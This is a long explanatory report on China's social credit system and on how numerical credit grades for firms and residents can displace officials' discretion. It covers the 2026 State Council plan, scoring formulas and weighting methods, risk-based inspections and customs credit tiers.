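# Social credit systems and the displacement of human judgement by scores in government

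## Social credit, official discretion and what it means for a score to prevail

China's social credit system is a collection of policies under which authorities record and grade how law-abiding and reliable companies, people and public bodies are, and reward or sanction them accordingly. It does not give every citizen a single national score, although foreign newspapers have often described it that way. But government departments grade companies, some cities grade their residents, and officials look at those grades when deciding whom to inspect, subsidise or serve first. Governments outside China score taxpayers, benefit claimants and criminal defendants in comparable ways. In each case, a grade may settle a decision that a person is legally expected to make.

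Suppose a small manufacturer asks its local industry bureau for a subsidy to replace old machinery. The official in charge reads the firm's file and sees that the environmental authority fined it two years ago after a pipe burst, and that the firm paid within a week and replaced the pipe. The official decides that the fine is a poor guide to whether the firm will spend the money properly, and approves the application. Now suppose the official sees only the firm's name and its grade, a C. The grade reflects the fine but not the burst pipe or the repair, because nobody enters such things in a database of penalties. The official could still approve the application, but would need a reason to depart from the grade and cannot see one.

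Chinese officials may soon consult scores more often when they make decisions. Under a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2026, departments grade firms from A to D and use the grades "as a reference" when they allocate subsidies (*Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, translation published by Backer, 2026). This wording could mean that officials treat the grade as one of many considerations or rely on it alone.

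### What the system consists of

Social credit covers far more than borrowing. The Chaoyang People's Congress Standing Committee's *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026), from a city in Liaoning province, define it as the state of a person's or organisation's good faith, observance of legal duties and performance of agreed obligations, so an unpaid fine counts as much as an unpaid loan. The regulations distinguish public credit information, which administrative bodies, courts and other bodies with public functions create or obtain in their work, from market credit information, which credit agencies and trade associations collect.

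Several different instruments draw on these records. Blacklists are official lists of parties that an agency or court has found to have committed specified serious violations. A party is either on such a list or off it. The best known list covers people and firms that fail to carry out court judgments. According to *How Orwellian Is Chinas Social Credit System?*, in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, those on it may not fly or buy luxury goods, and cannot hold certain jobs. The general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued Opinions on the system in March 2025, which appear in full in the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission's *Notice Forwarding the Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2026). Under them, each ministry must set out in formal rules the conditions and procedure for entering and leaving its list. Entry therefore follows from a finding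 about what a party did. Yu and Creemers, in *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, describe authorities as placing low scorers on blacklists, but that does not fit these rules, because a low score is not such a finding.

The grades in the subsidy example are enterprise evaluations. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, runs a comprehensive evaluation of a firm's conduct in all fields, and ministries run industry evaluations for their own sectors.

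Some cities also score their residents. In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags (2025) compared a selection of these schemes using public documents and apps. The schemes varied widely, from simple additions and deductions of points to models that cities claim can assess people in real time. Chen and Grossklags caution that unpublished rules may also shape local practice. Xiamen's "Egret score" is a fairly mild case. It is part of a scheme that spares hospital patients advance payments and repeated queues at the cashier, and 999,000 residents had signed up by the end of July 2026 (Fujian Daily, *Fujian Social Credit Regulations to Take Effect on September 16*, 2026). The central authorities also score the cities on how well they run social credit and on their business environment.

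Sesame Credit is a commercial score, separate from the government's systems. It was built by Alibaba, the online retail and payments company, and mixed a loyalty scheme with user ratings. It came out of a trial in which the central bank let eight companies experiment with credit scoring. According to Schweizer Monat, none of the eight received a permanent licence, and the central bank set up a joint company, Baihang Credit, in their place. Journalists mistook the Alibaba product for a trial run of a government score, which probably explains much of the belief that every Chinese citizen has one.

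Chen and Grossklags report that earlier researchers had found no universal scoring regime at the national level. The 2025 Opinions are consistent with this finding. They allow, but do not require, localities and departments "with the conditions" to do so to evaluate individuals and use the results as a reference for rewards. This permission does not extend to penalties. The central bank does keep a register that covers a large share of adults (32.97 million people in Fujian province alone, by Fujian Daily's count), but it records financial credit, much like a credit bureau's files elsewhere.

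### From the 2014 plan to the unfinished law

The system grew out of weak law enforcement and a run of scandals. During the 1990s local governments shared so little information that a person convicted in one town could move to the next and start again. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) describes how the Party looked for a technological remedy to a wider crisis of trust. One of the worst episodes was the contaminated infant formula of 2008, which killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital. In 2014 the State Council published a Planning Outline for the years to 2020. Cities tried out their own versions, and some officials went beyond the law. One mayor tried to penalise people who changed jobs too often. In late 2020 the central government tightened its control of the system, ordering a review of existing blacklists and confining new ones to grounds in central laws,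 regulations and policies. A draft national law followed in 2022, with public comment open until December 14 (China Briefing, *Building China's Social Credit System*, 2022). The legislature has not passed it. The five-year legislative plan, translated by the website NPC Observer (2023), puts the bill in the second category, for drafts to be submitted once conditions are ripe. The site's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as "not yet enacted" on January 17, 2026. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) revised its work plan for the year on April 20 and did not include the bill in any of the plan's three tiers. The committee can add bills during the year, so passage in 2026 looks unlikely but not impossible.

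Local legislatures have continued to pass social credit regulations without a single national statute. Fujian's regulation, with 53 articles, took effect in September 2026, and Chaoyang's received provincial approval in July. What an official may do with a grade therefore depends on central policy papers, ministry rules and the regulation of the particular province or city.

### Discretion, and where it goes

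Discretion is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. An official has almost no discretion when applying a rule that grants 10,000 yuan to every firm with fewer than fifty employees, but a great deal when the rule allows the bureau to support firms it considers reliable.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of official discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their choices together make up the policy that people actually receive. A legislature may promise help to the needy, but a caseworker decides who seems needy. Because these workers have too many cases and too little information, they ration their time and sort people into rough types. The official who reads the manufacturer's file with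 care is therefore somewhat idealised, and a fair comparison sets the grade against hurried officials as well as careful ones.

Computers shift discretion from the officials who handle cases to the people who turn a statute into categories and code. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In what they call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through a computer, with templates and decision trees that narrow their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes the ordinary case from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. In the subsidy example, whoever decided how much a fine should lower a grade made a choice about thousands of firms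 at once, without looking at any of them.

Limiting official discretion is part of the attraction of automation for the Chinese leadership. Yu and Creemers explain that automation may reduce the discretion of local officials, and with it corruption, either because officials no longer make the decisions or because they are more closely scrutinised. Official texts contrast the "rule of law" with the "rule of man", and Yu and Creemers take the leadership's main aim to be reducing human inconsistency. The argument is a serious one, because the discretion that lets an official forgive a fine when a pipe has burst also lets the official forgive a cousin's fine.

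Schweizer Monat argues that China's system makes no decisions of its own and only adds consequences to those of officials and courts, which would make the whole concern misplaced there. This is largely right for blacklists, where a travel ban, for example, follows from somebody's finding that a debtor failed to obey a judgment. The argument works less well for grades, which the article, written years before the 2026 plan, hardly discusses. When a department combines a fine, a late filing and a lost lawsuit into a C, three authorities have each decided something about the firm, but none has decided that it is a poor candidate for a subsidy. That is a new judgement produced by the formula that combines their decisions.

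### Four degrees of authority

In this report, "algorithmic supremacy" means that a score settles a decision that the law or the institution assigns to human judgement. The term has no settled technical meaning. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns records into a result, so a points table counts and no artificial intelligence is necessary. A fixed speeding fine that a camera triggers is not algorithmic supremacy if the legislature openly took that decision away from officials. The term is narrower than "algocracy", which the sociologist A. Aneesh coined and the philosopher John Danaher later took up for governance that algorithms organise and constrain.

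A score can carry more or less authority over a decision, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

| Authority of the score | What the official does with it | A grade of C in the subsidy case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Weighs it with everything else | The official notes the C and reads the file |
| Recommendation | Starts from the outcome it points to, but may depart from it freely | The software proposes a refusal; the official may approve without special justification |
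| Presumption that must be rebutted | Follows it unless someone produces evidence against it | The bureau refuses unless the firm shows that the grade is misleading |
| Automatic consequence | Nothing, since the outcome follows from the score | The system rejects the application before anyone reads it |

Published scales similar to this one measure other things. Ulrik Roehl's typology, which Yu and Creemers summarise, has six levels: no automation, software that gathers and presents data, software that suggests procedural steps, software that supports the decision, automated decisions and autonomous decisions. It measures how much of the work the software does, which doesn't determine whether a grade binds officials. A strict rule could bind every official to a grade that a clerk worked out with pencil and paper, while everyone could ignore the grades from a sophisticated model. Chen and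 Grossklags borrow a framework from Daithí Mac Síthigh and Mathias Siems with eight factors, one of which is whether a rating's results are "indicative or definitive". That factor is closer to what this scale measures, but its two categories leave out the presumption, which moves the burden of proof from the bureau to the firm.

The written rule sets only the formal degree to which a score prevails. In the Chinese plan, a firm's grade is a reference for subsidies, so it counts as information or perhaps a recommendation, while a D in the comprehensive evaluation automatically rules out an A in the industry one. In practice, officials can give a grade more weight than the rule does. If they refuse every firm with a C, the grade works as an automatic consequence without any change to the regulation.

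### Signs that a score prevails

A score can come to prevail over officials' judgement without this appearing in any legal text, so an observer has to look at how officials behave. Three things suggest that it has: officials rarely depart from what the score recommends or implies, the reasons they give only repeat the score, and nobody can say what evidence would change the result.

Rare overrides don't prove that a score has displaced officials' judgement, because officials rarely have reason to depart from a score that is usually right. Suppose a bureau decides 1,000 applications and departs from the score in five. If six files contained an important fact that the score had missed, the officials caught nearly all of them. If 200 files did, the officials missed nearly all of them and were probably not checking. The number of overrides is the same in both cases, so an auditor also has to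 read a sample of the files.

The reasons officials give are easier to check. If a refusal states that "the firm still owes twelve workers the wages that a court awarded them in March", the firm can respond by showing that it paid. It has no comparable way to answer "Refused because the firm's credit grade is C". However, a standard sentence does not prove that the official failed to consider the case, since a conscientious official with a heavy caseload may read the whole file and then paste one in.

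The remaining sign, probably the most telling, is how the official answers when asked, before the decision, what the firm could show to gain approval. An official who is exercising judgement can name something, such as a receipt for the repair, a clean inspection since the fine or a bank guarantee. If the only answer is "a B", the official is passing on a result. The firm must then get the grade changed, either by objecting to the department that issued it or through credit repair, the procedure for removing a negative record after a party has corrected the violation. The bureau with the power to grant the subsidy may play no part in either process.

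## How a public credit score is calculated

To calculate most public credit scores, an agency gathers a firm's official records, gives points for each kind of record and adds them up. The total determines the firm's grade. Anyone with the table of points could do the calculation by hand. The important choices are which records count, for how long and for how much, and they are made before the calculation.

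Hebei Province's draft *Measures for Graded and Classified Enterprise Credit Management*, circulated for comment in about 2021, comes with an unusually complete table that lists every indicator, point value and cut-off. The draft may never have become a rule. *Specifications for Comprehensive Evaluation of Public Credit* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and its standards agency, sets out indicators and a method but no weights. It took effect on June 1, 2025.

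### Collecting the records

A government platform files records from departments and courts under each Chinese firm's registration code. Under Zhejiang Province's grading rules for cosmetics makers, the office that carries out an inspection or imposes a penalty also enters the record, normally within 15 working days. Hebei Province's draft rules let firms report their own donations, volunteering and awards. The province posts each claim online for five working days and counts it if nobody objects, but deducts 50 points for a false claim.

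Officials collect data on more than violations. Cities improve their own ratings under the 2026 *City Credit Monitoring and Early Warning Indicators* by reporting data on firms' health insurance, housing fund payments and water bills. But the platform can only include what some authority has noticed. A careless firm that inspectors visit every quarter will probably have more penalties on file than an equally careless one they never visit.

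### Choosing what counts

Under the national standard, evaluators look at a firm's court sanctions, penalties, inspections and confirmed complaints, and at whether it has kept its agreements. They also look at registered capital, number of staff, years in business and patents, which have little to do with whether a firm obeys the law. One indicator is the credit standing of the firm's directors, senior managers and controlling owners, so a firm can lose marks for something a director did elsewhere.

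Each indicator also needs a time limit. The national evaluation counts serious penalties, such as a revoked licence or an order to close, for three years and ordinary ones for one year. Hebei's draft counts most records for two years. An eighteen-month-old ordinary fine therefore lowers a firm's score under Hebei's draft but no longer counts in the national evaluation.

Chen and Grossklags compared the models used to score firms in Zhejiang, the southern city of Guangzhou, and Changde and Yongzhou, two cities in Hunan province. Each model has five dimensions, and compliance, which broadly means a firm's administrative and court record, always carries the most weight, at more than 40 per cent. "Social responsibility" is worth 185 of 1,000 points in Zhejiang and 120 in Changde. In Zhejiang it mostly means charity and honours, in Guangzhou it means paying taxes and social insurance, and the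 two Hunan cities count both.

### Adding up the points

The general formula is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here S is the total, xᵢ is the firm's result on indicator i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the indicator's weight, the most points it can contribute. The weights usually add up to 100 or 1,000. In Hebei's table, the penalty indicator has a weight of 100. A firm with one or two ordinary penalties in two years has a result of 0.5, so it gets 50 points. The drafters wrote the formula as a plain sum because the table already states the results in points.

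Adding up points lets a firm offset a bad result under one heading with a good one under another. Some schemes also limit how much a firm can lose under each heading. The Zhejiang Department of Ecology and Environment (2020) starts every firm at 1,000 points: 300 for obeying environmental law, 300 for environmental management and 400 for social responsibility. It deducts points for bad conduct until a heading reaches zero. A firm that has lost all 300 points for legal compliance could therefore break the law again without lowering its total, although a serious enough violation could still put it on a blacklist. Social responsibility also carries more points than obeying the law, which is odd for a scheme run by an environmental regulator.

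A scoring table can also contain mistakes. Hebei's draft awards 30 points to firms on the official list of abnormal operations, which a firm can join by failing to file an annual report, and none to firms that are not on it. The drafters almost certainly swapped the two rows. A programmer who copied the table as written would have given the 30 points to the wrong firms.

### Turning expert opinion into weights

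Chen and Grossklags report that cities set weights using "big data technology", the analytic hierarchy process and the Delphi method. The last two are structured ways of collecting experts' opinions.

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. Experts find it hard to say outright that compliance deserves 43 per cent, so the method asks them to compare indicators two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). Suppose an expert judges compliance twice as important as financial health and four times as important as social responsibility, and financial health twice as important as social responsibility. The answers form a table, or matrix:

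| | Compliance | Financial health | Social responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Financial health | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Social responsibility | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

These answers are perfectly consistent, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or about 571, 286 and 143 points out of 1,000. Real answers rarely are. An expert might, for example, say that compliance is six times as important as social responsibility and leave the other answers unchanged. The method then takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights w that solves Aw = λw, where A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. With n indicators and perfectly consistent answers, λ equals n. The further λ rises above n, the less consistent the answers are, and analysts usually ask the expert to reconsider when a standard measure of this gap exceeds 0.1. This check does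 not detect answers that are consistent but mistaken.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, deals with disagreement between experts. Each member of a panel proposes weights anonymously. An organiser sends back a summary, such as the median and the range, often with the reasons for unusual answers, and the members revise their proposals. If five experts first give social responsibility 60, 100, 120, 150 and 300 points, the one who said 300 can defend the figure or move towards the median of 120. The rounds end when the answers stop changing much. Anonymity keeps a senior official from intimidating the others by rank, but the final figure doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

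The national standard provides for a more statistical approach. Evaluators adjust the weights using a sample of firms, then test whether the resulting grades separate risky firms from safe ones and stay reasonably stable over time. This could correct the experts' mistakes. But someone has to decide whether "risky" means likely to go bankrupt, cheat customers, receive another fine or something else, and the standard does not specify an outcome.

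### Cutting the total into grades

Under Hebei's draft, a firm needs at least 850 points and two years without a record of dishonesty to get an A. Normally, a firm with at least 600 points but fewer than 850 gets a B, and one with fewer than 600 gets a C. Some facts determine the grade regardless of the total. A firm gets a C if it receives more than five penalties in one year or a single order to stop production. A firm on an industry blacklist gets a D and no score. Nationally, a firm likewise gets a D, the lowest grade, when an authority has placed it on a list of serious violators.

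Other places use different grades and cut-offs. Yongzhou has four grades, Zhejiang and Changde five, and Guangzhou nine. A firm needs 850 points for the top grade in Zhejiang but 800 in either Changde or Yongzhou, both in Hunan. (Chen and Grossklags introduce the comparison as one with Changde but then name Yongzhou, so it is unclear which they mean.) The lower cut-offs differ even more. A firm with 690 points would get an E, the lowest grade, from Zhejiang's cosmetics regulator but could get a B under Hebei's draft.

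### Grades that feed other grades

A firm can hold several of these grades at once. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission sent the provinces its first evaluation of 33 million businesses. Its *Notice on Transmitting and Applying Public Credit Evaluation Results* told them to use the results as a basic reference alongside local and industry evaluations, which the national one did not replace.

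The tax authorities run the largest industry evaluation. Since July 2025 their grades have covered the payment of social insurance contributions as well as taxes. According to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026), they had evaluated 54.67 million businesses by June 2026. They classed 47.11 million of these as creditworthy and gave 7.88 million, or 14.4 per cent, the top grade, A. During the year, 18.15 million businesses repaired their records, but only 3.88 million of them moved up a grade as a result.

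Tax grades then enter other calculations. The tax grade is one of 18 indicators in the *Scoring Rules for the Credit Evaluation of Market Entities* from Guangzhou's Nansha district, and the national evaluation also counts an A from the tax authorities in a firm's favour. In Hebei's draft, industry grades contribute up to 50 points to the comprehensive score, and industry regulators are supposed to consult the comprehensive grade when they set their own. One unpaid tax bill can therefore count against a firm twice, as a debt and through a lower tax grade. An official who sees several poor results may mistake them for independent evidence when they all stem from the same bill.

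### Two firms with 810 points

The two firms in this example are invented, but the points come from Hebei's table, with the swapped rows corrected. The first firm resembles the manufacturer with the burst pipe. It has one ordinary fine from the past two years. It has paid the fine but has not yet applied for credit repair. The second firm has no fines. It broke a contract, has not fully paid a debt that a court is enforcing, and owes social insurance contributions for its workers, but it has given to charity twice. The firms score the same on everything else.

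| Indicator (maximum points) | Firm with the burst pipe | Firm with unpaid debts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts and promises (40) | 40 | 0 |
| Administrative penalties (100) | 50 | 100 |
| Credit repair (50) | 0 | 50 |
| Court enforcement (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Taxes, social insurance and utility bills (50) | 50 | 0 |
| Charitable donations (20) | 0 | 20 |
| All other indicators (710) | 640 | 640 |
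| **Total** | **810** | **810** |

Both firms get a B. The first firm loses 50 points for its fine and another 50 for not having repaired the record. The second firm loses only 50 for its unpaid social insurance and gains back 20 for its two donations. Since the points depend on the number of donations and not their size, two very small gifts would earn the same 20 points. An official deciding on a subsidy for new machines would probably want to treat these firms differently, but the number 810 would give the official no reason to look more closely.

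The same conduct can also earn a firm different scores in different places. Suppose a firm earns every available point except those for social responsibility. With Zhejiang's weights it has 1,000 − 185 = 815 points and misses the province's top grade. With Changde's weights it has 1,000 − 120 = 880 points, which would be enough for the top grade in Zhejiang.

### What the total discards

Many histories can produce the same total, so nobody can work out the history from the total. Much of the detail is lost earlier, when a record is converted into a point. The fine for the burst pipe counts as one penalty, and so would a fine for deliberately dumping waste at night. Context is also lost, because Hebei applies the same thresholds to a workshop with ten employees and a company with forty factories, which has many more opportunities to be fined.

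Disputed facts are a further problem. The national evaluation counts complaints and press reports only after an authority has confirmed them, which guards against rumour. But Hebei's penalty indicator has no separate value for a penalty that the firm has appealed and may well get overturned. The penalty either counts or doesn't, and the total doesn't show that part of it is in doubt.

The national standard describes its evaluation as free of subjective judgement. This is true in the narrow sense that no official forms an opinion of the particular firm, but an inspector chose to fine the firm when a warning might have been enough, and other people chose the time limits, weights and cut-offs. These choices can have odd results. In Hebei's table, a firm less than a year old with a spotless record loses 60 points for its age and 90 for having no donations, volunteering, awards or place on an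 official list of trustworthy firms. That leaves exactly 850, so the firm needs full marks in both of the other evaluations that the table draws on to get an A.

Some evidence suggests that such choices favour particular firms. Lin and Milhaupt (2023), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, analysed scores from Zhejiang, the only local government that had published them, and found that politically connected firms scored higher. They traced the difference to the social responsibility category, which rewards government awards and contributions to causes that the Communist Party approves. The effect is small. In the paper's online supplement (2022), politically connected firms scored about 1.3 per cent higher, after allowing for size, age, debt and state ownership. For a firm near 850 points, that is about 11 points, which matters only close to a cut-off. The result is still troubling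 for a measure of legal compliance, because the scoring rules can produce this advantage without any official doing a firm a favour.

### Scores for residents

Chen and Grossklags found 56 systems that score individuals, 55 in cities and one covering the island province of Hainan, all launched between 2017 and 2022. Zhejiang had twelve and Shandong ten, while cities in the west usually had none. Most systems start residents at a default score and adjust it for their conduct, but they also draw on personal details such as education, profession and marital status. Some hardly function, such as those in Hohhot, Anqing and Xianning, which had no clear scoring method.

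Changde and Yiwu, a trading city in Zhejiang, publish how many points they add or deduct for particular acts. In Changde, a charitable donation earns 20 points and breaking a public smoking ban loses 30. In Yiwu, a donation of less than 3,000 yuan (about $415) earns nothing, one of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan earns two points, and a larger one earns three, while ignoring a traffic signal loses one point. A Yiwu driver who has run two red lights can therefore restore the score by donating 3,000 yuan. Chen and Grossklags object that such lists turn moral conduct into something people can buy, and that the rich can buy it more easily.

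Hangzhou's Qianjiang Score has more than five million registered users, but the city keeps the scoring model secret. Residents have a harder time gaming a score when they don't know what an act is worth, and Chen and Grossklags suggest that some cities may withhold this information on purpose, so that people behave carefully in everything they do. But secrecy also prevents residents from showing that the city misapplied a rule. It does not seem a good solution to the Yiwu problem, because Yiwu could stop giving points for donations. If a score counted only violations, and the city published how many points each one loses, residents could do little to improve their scores except obey the rules.

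Objections to local scores have also come from within the government. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (2019) reports that in 2015 the central bank halted a scoring system launched by the social welfare bureau of Jiaxing, also in Zhejiang, on the grounds that it treated people unfairly.

### Why the arithmetic is simple, and what machine learning would change

In machine learning, a computer works out from past cases how records relate to an outcome, whereas a points table uses weights that people have chosen. *Governance by Algorithm* (Zuo, 2020) describes machine learning as a key part of social credit and discusses a city score that Hangzhou's government created with Sesame Credit in 2016. The published models look much simpler. Hebei's drafters promised big data, cloud computing and machine learning, but attached a table of points to add up.

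A government has good reasons to prefer the table. It can issue the table as a rule, every department can apply it the same way, and a firm can check the result. The table also doesn't need an agreed measure of success, as a trained model would. A bank can train a model on past loans because it knows which borrowers repaid, but no database records which firms were "trustworthy".

A learning system would need a substitute, such as whether a firm received a penalty in the following year. The simplest version, logistic regression, still begins with a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

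P(penalty next year) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The computer chooses the weights b₀ to bₙ so that the predicted probabilities fit what happened to past firms as closely as possible. This could improve on Hebei's table. If donations predicted nothing, their weight would fall towards zero, and the model might also adjust for the fact that a fine and an unrepaired record carry largely the same information. More flexible methods let the effect of one record depend on others, so that a late filing counts for little by itself but for a lot after two fines.

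With a trained model, a fine no longer deducts a fixed number of points. It might lower one firm's score by 10 points and another's by 60, and an official would struggle to tell either firm why. Penalties are also a poor measure of honesty, because a firm receives them only when inspectors find violations. If inspectors concentrate on firms with low scores, they will find more violations there, and the model will then be retrained on those findings as if they proved the scores right.

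There is little public evidence that Chinese governments used machine learning for these scores in 2025 or 2026. The national standard calls for cluster analysis, which groups similar firms, and for weights tuned on sample data. These ordinary statistical techniques could be used in anything from a slightly adjusted points table to a learned model. Hangzhou has a big data laboratory that continually tests and refines its score. Chen and Grossklags presume that the model behind the score is complex, but the city has not disclosed it.

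## How a score turns into inspections, benefits and restrictions

A grade affects a firm only when somebody attaches a consequence to it, such as an inspection, a cheaper loan or a refused subsidy. In China, the State Council's 2026 plan now contains the general rules for attaching these consequences. Blacklists have separate rules, a different trigger and harsher consequences, though the two systems are linked in several places.

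### The 2026 plan, clause by clause

Clause I of the plan separates public credit evaluation, which government departments carry out for administrative purposes, from market evaluation, which credit agencies and trade associations carry out for purposes such as lending. The State Council wants the two to merge gradually into one system. CMS, an international law firm, notes in its guide to the rules that companies do not yet have a single overall rating, but it expects one later.

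Clause II makes the comprehensive evaluation the basis for the industry evaluations. In Backer's translation, the aims include "mutual recognition of evaluation results", which suggests that each department must accept the others' grades. The Chinese term, *huzhi*, is weaker and means only that departments know one another's results.

Clause III sets a common format for grades, from A to D, and a department that uses points must state which range corresponds to each grade. Every department must publish its rules and re-evaluate each firm within a year. The clause also forbids departments to use grades as a pretext for unlawful market barriers, or to cut public services to which a firm is legally entitled, though a bad grade can still count against a firm that seeks favourable treatment.

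Clause IV contains the main link between grades and decisions. It requires sector regulators to supervise firms differently "on the basis of" (*yiju*) their industry grades, but only to "refer to" (*cankao*) those grades when they choose firms for commendations, conveniences such as fast-track services, or subsidies. A bureau would break the rule if it never looked at the grades, but it could look at the manufacturer's C, read about the burst pipe and still pay the subsidy. The clause does not specify how much a C should count, and an official who departs from the grade need not record a reason.

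Clause VI requires each sector regulator to include the National Development and Reform Commission's comprehensive grade among its own indicators, although the regulator can choose the weight. The regulator may not give an A to any firm with a comprehensive D, even if it has inspected the firm's factory for ten years and considers it the best in the province. It can still choose between B, C and D.

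Other clauses extend the grades beyond government. Clause V provides for departments to share results and post them on Credit China, the government's public website for credit records. Under clauses VIII and IX, the State Council encourages banks to use the grades in setting credit limits and interest rates, and to ask highly graded firms for less collateral. It also encourages online platforms to steer customers towards trustworthy sellers and to set up a system for jointly restricting untrustworthy ones. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents easier financing for small firms as a main purpose of the plan. This could benefit a small firm with a clean record but little property to pledge.

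The State Council intended the grades as information. Companies use them voluntarily, and the plan makes them responsible for how they do so. But a bank can use the grades in a way that removes its own employees' discretion. Suppose its head office decides to add half a percentage point to the interest rate of every firm with a C. The manufacturer then pays an extra 10,000 yuan a year on a loan of 2 million yuan. The increase is automatic, so the loan officer, who might have listened to the story of the pipe, sees only the final rate.

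On the scale of four degrees, from information to automatic consequence, the plan's provisions fall as follows.

| Provision | Authority of the grade | Who can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departments share and publish results (V, VI) | Information | Anyone who reads them |
| Regulators refer to grades for subsidies, commendations and fast-track services (IV) | Information or recommendation | The official who handles the application |
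| Regulators supervise firms according to their grades (IV) | Anything from recommendation to automatic consequence, depending on the sector's rules | The regulator that writes those rules |
| The comprehensive grade counts towards the industry grade (VI) | Automatic consequence | The regulator, when it sets the weight |
| A comprehensive D excludes an industry A (VI) | Automatic consequence | Nobody in the sector |
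| Banks and platforms use the grades (VIII, IX) | Information, unless the company builds them into its software | The company |

None of the clauses creates a presumption. A presumption sounds harsher than a reference, but it would give the firm a chance to present evidence. A firm gets no such chance if an official quietly refuses everyone graded C while "referring" to the grade.

The plan also does not require anyone to review a grade before it takes effect. A firm may object once it has its result, and the department must then check it. Until then, the first official to consider the circumstances behind a fine may be the one deciding on the subsidy, who has the grade but may not have the file. That official cannot correct the grade, and anyone who alters a grade without authority faces liability, but the plan sets no penalty for granting the subsidy despite the grade.

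### Choosing whom to inspect

Under Clause IV's "differentiated" supervision, also known as credit-based supervision, regulators check firms more or less often depending on their records. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles matters such as company registration and product quality, already sorts firms this way. According to Mondaq's *China's SAMR Introduces New Rules to Advance the Classified Management*, the agency estimates how likely each firm is to break the law and assigns it a risk level from A (low) to D (high).

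According to China Briefing's *China’s Corporate Credit Risk Classification System*, inspectors seldom choose A firms for random inspections, except after a complaint, a tip from another department or a warning from data monitoring. They inspect B firms at the usual frequency and C firms more often. In Mondaq's account, regulators "may" inspect A firms less often, so an inspector who has doubts about an A firm can still visit it. But if software uses these frequencies to draw up the week's list of visits, a firm's chance of a visit depends on its risk level and no longer on the inspector's choice.

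The regulator publishes the results of these inspections but keeps the risk level for internal use. A firm may notice more frequent inspections without learning that its C rating caused them. The 2026 plan lets firms look up their own public credit evaluations but doesn't mention this risk classification, so it is unclear whether they can look up their risk level too.

The case for targeting inspections is strong. China Daily reports that Pu Chun, deputy head of the market regulator, put the number of enterprises at about 48 million and said the regulator urgently needed risk classification to use its resources well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district has 1,000 firms, 100 of them risky, and that an inspector would find a violation at half of the risky firms and 5 per cent of the others. The district can make 200 visits. If it picks firms at random, it visits about 20 risky firms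 and 180 others and finds 10 + 9 = 19 violations. If it visits all the risky firms and 100 of the others, it finds 50 + 5 = 55.

A rule that keeps inspectors away from firms with good records also helps honest firms, because inspections take up their time and give some inspectors an excuse to abuse their power. Yang (2026), in *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises*, reports that since March 2025 the authorities have dealt with more than 66,000 tip-offs about law enforcement problems affecting businesses, and helped companies recover 30.7 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion.

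All this depends on whether the grades identify the risky firms, and local practice has been uneven. In its social credit plan for 2021 to 2025, Zhejiang's provincial government (2021) reported that it had largely built its systems for indicators, credit-based supervision, and evaluation with joint rewards and punishments, all served by one provincial platform. It also admitted that practice across the province was still unbalanced and poorly standardised. The 2026 plan is meant to address this nationally. Where no national rules exist, local authorities may in principle no longer run their own industry evaluations without the sector regulator's approval, and regulators must clear out unauthorised schemes by the end of 2026.

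### Five tiers at customs

The customs scheme is the most detailed of these. The General Administration of Customs (2026) introduced five tiers on April 1 in its *Measures for Credit Management of Enterprises Registered with and Filed by Customs*: advanced certified, certified, regular, dishonest and seriously dishonest. According to Zhou in *China Customs Compliance Alert*, the two certified tiers bring quicker clearance and usually fewer physical inspections, and foreign customs services that have agreements with China recognise them. Regular firms get standard treatment. Dishonest firms face more inspections and lose privileges, and seriously dishonest firms also go on a national blacklist.

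To move up these tiers, a firm must apply for a certificate. Qualified officers then visit it to check its internal controls, finances and security, and they normally have 90 days to decide. A firm falls to the dishonest tier when it meets any one of a list of conditions, such as owing tax more than three months after the deadline or receiving a penalty for smuggling.

Unlike Hebei's points table, one of these conditions takes account of a firm's size. A firm counts as dishonest if, within a year, the number of its penalties for breaking customs supervision rules exceeds one-thousandth of the number of documents it filed the year before, and those penalties total more than 1 million yuan. There is an exception if the total is no more than 1 per cent of the value of the firm's trade in the previous year. A firm that filed 20,000 documents would therefore fall to the lower tier after 21 penalties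 totalling 1.2 million yuan, unless it had traded goods worth at least 120 million yuan. Warnings and penalties under the simplified procedure don't count. These rules make the tier a better guide to a firm's conduct than a simple count of fines, without relying on an officer's impression.

The blacklist shows how officials can lose discretion when an agency spells out how to apply a rule. Under article 16 of the measures, officers decide whether a violation is serious by weighing factors together, including danger to public health, disruption of fair competition, malicious intent, the size of the penalty and the effect on society. The measures date from January 13, and on March 27 a customs announcement on implementing them listed circumstances that customs must treat as serious. These include penalties totalling more than 2.5 million yuan within a year for breaking inspection and quarantine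 rules, and any criminal punishment for a customs offence. An officer who applies that list no longer needs to consider whether the firm acted maliciously.

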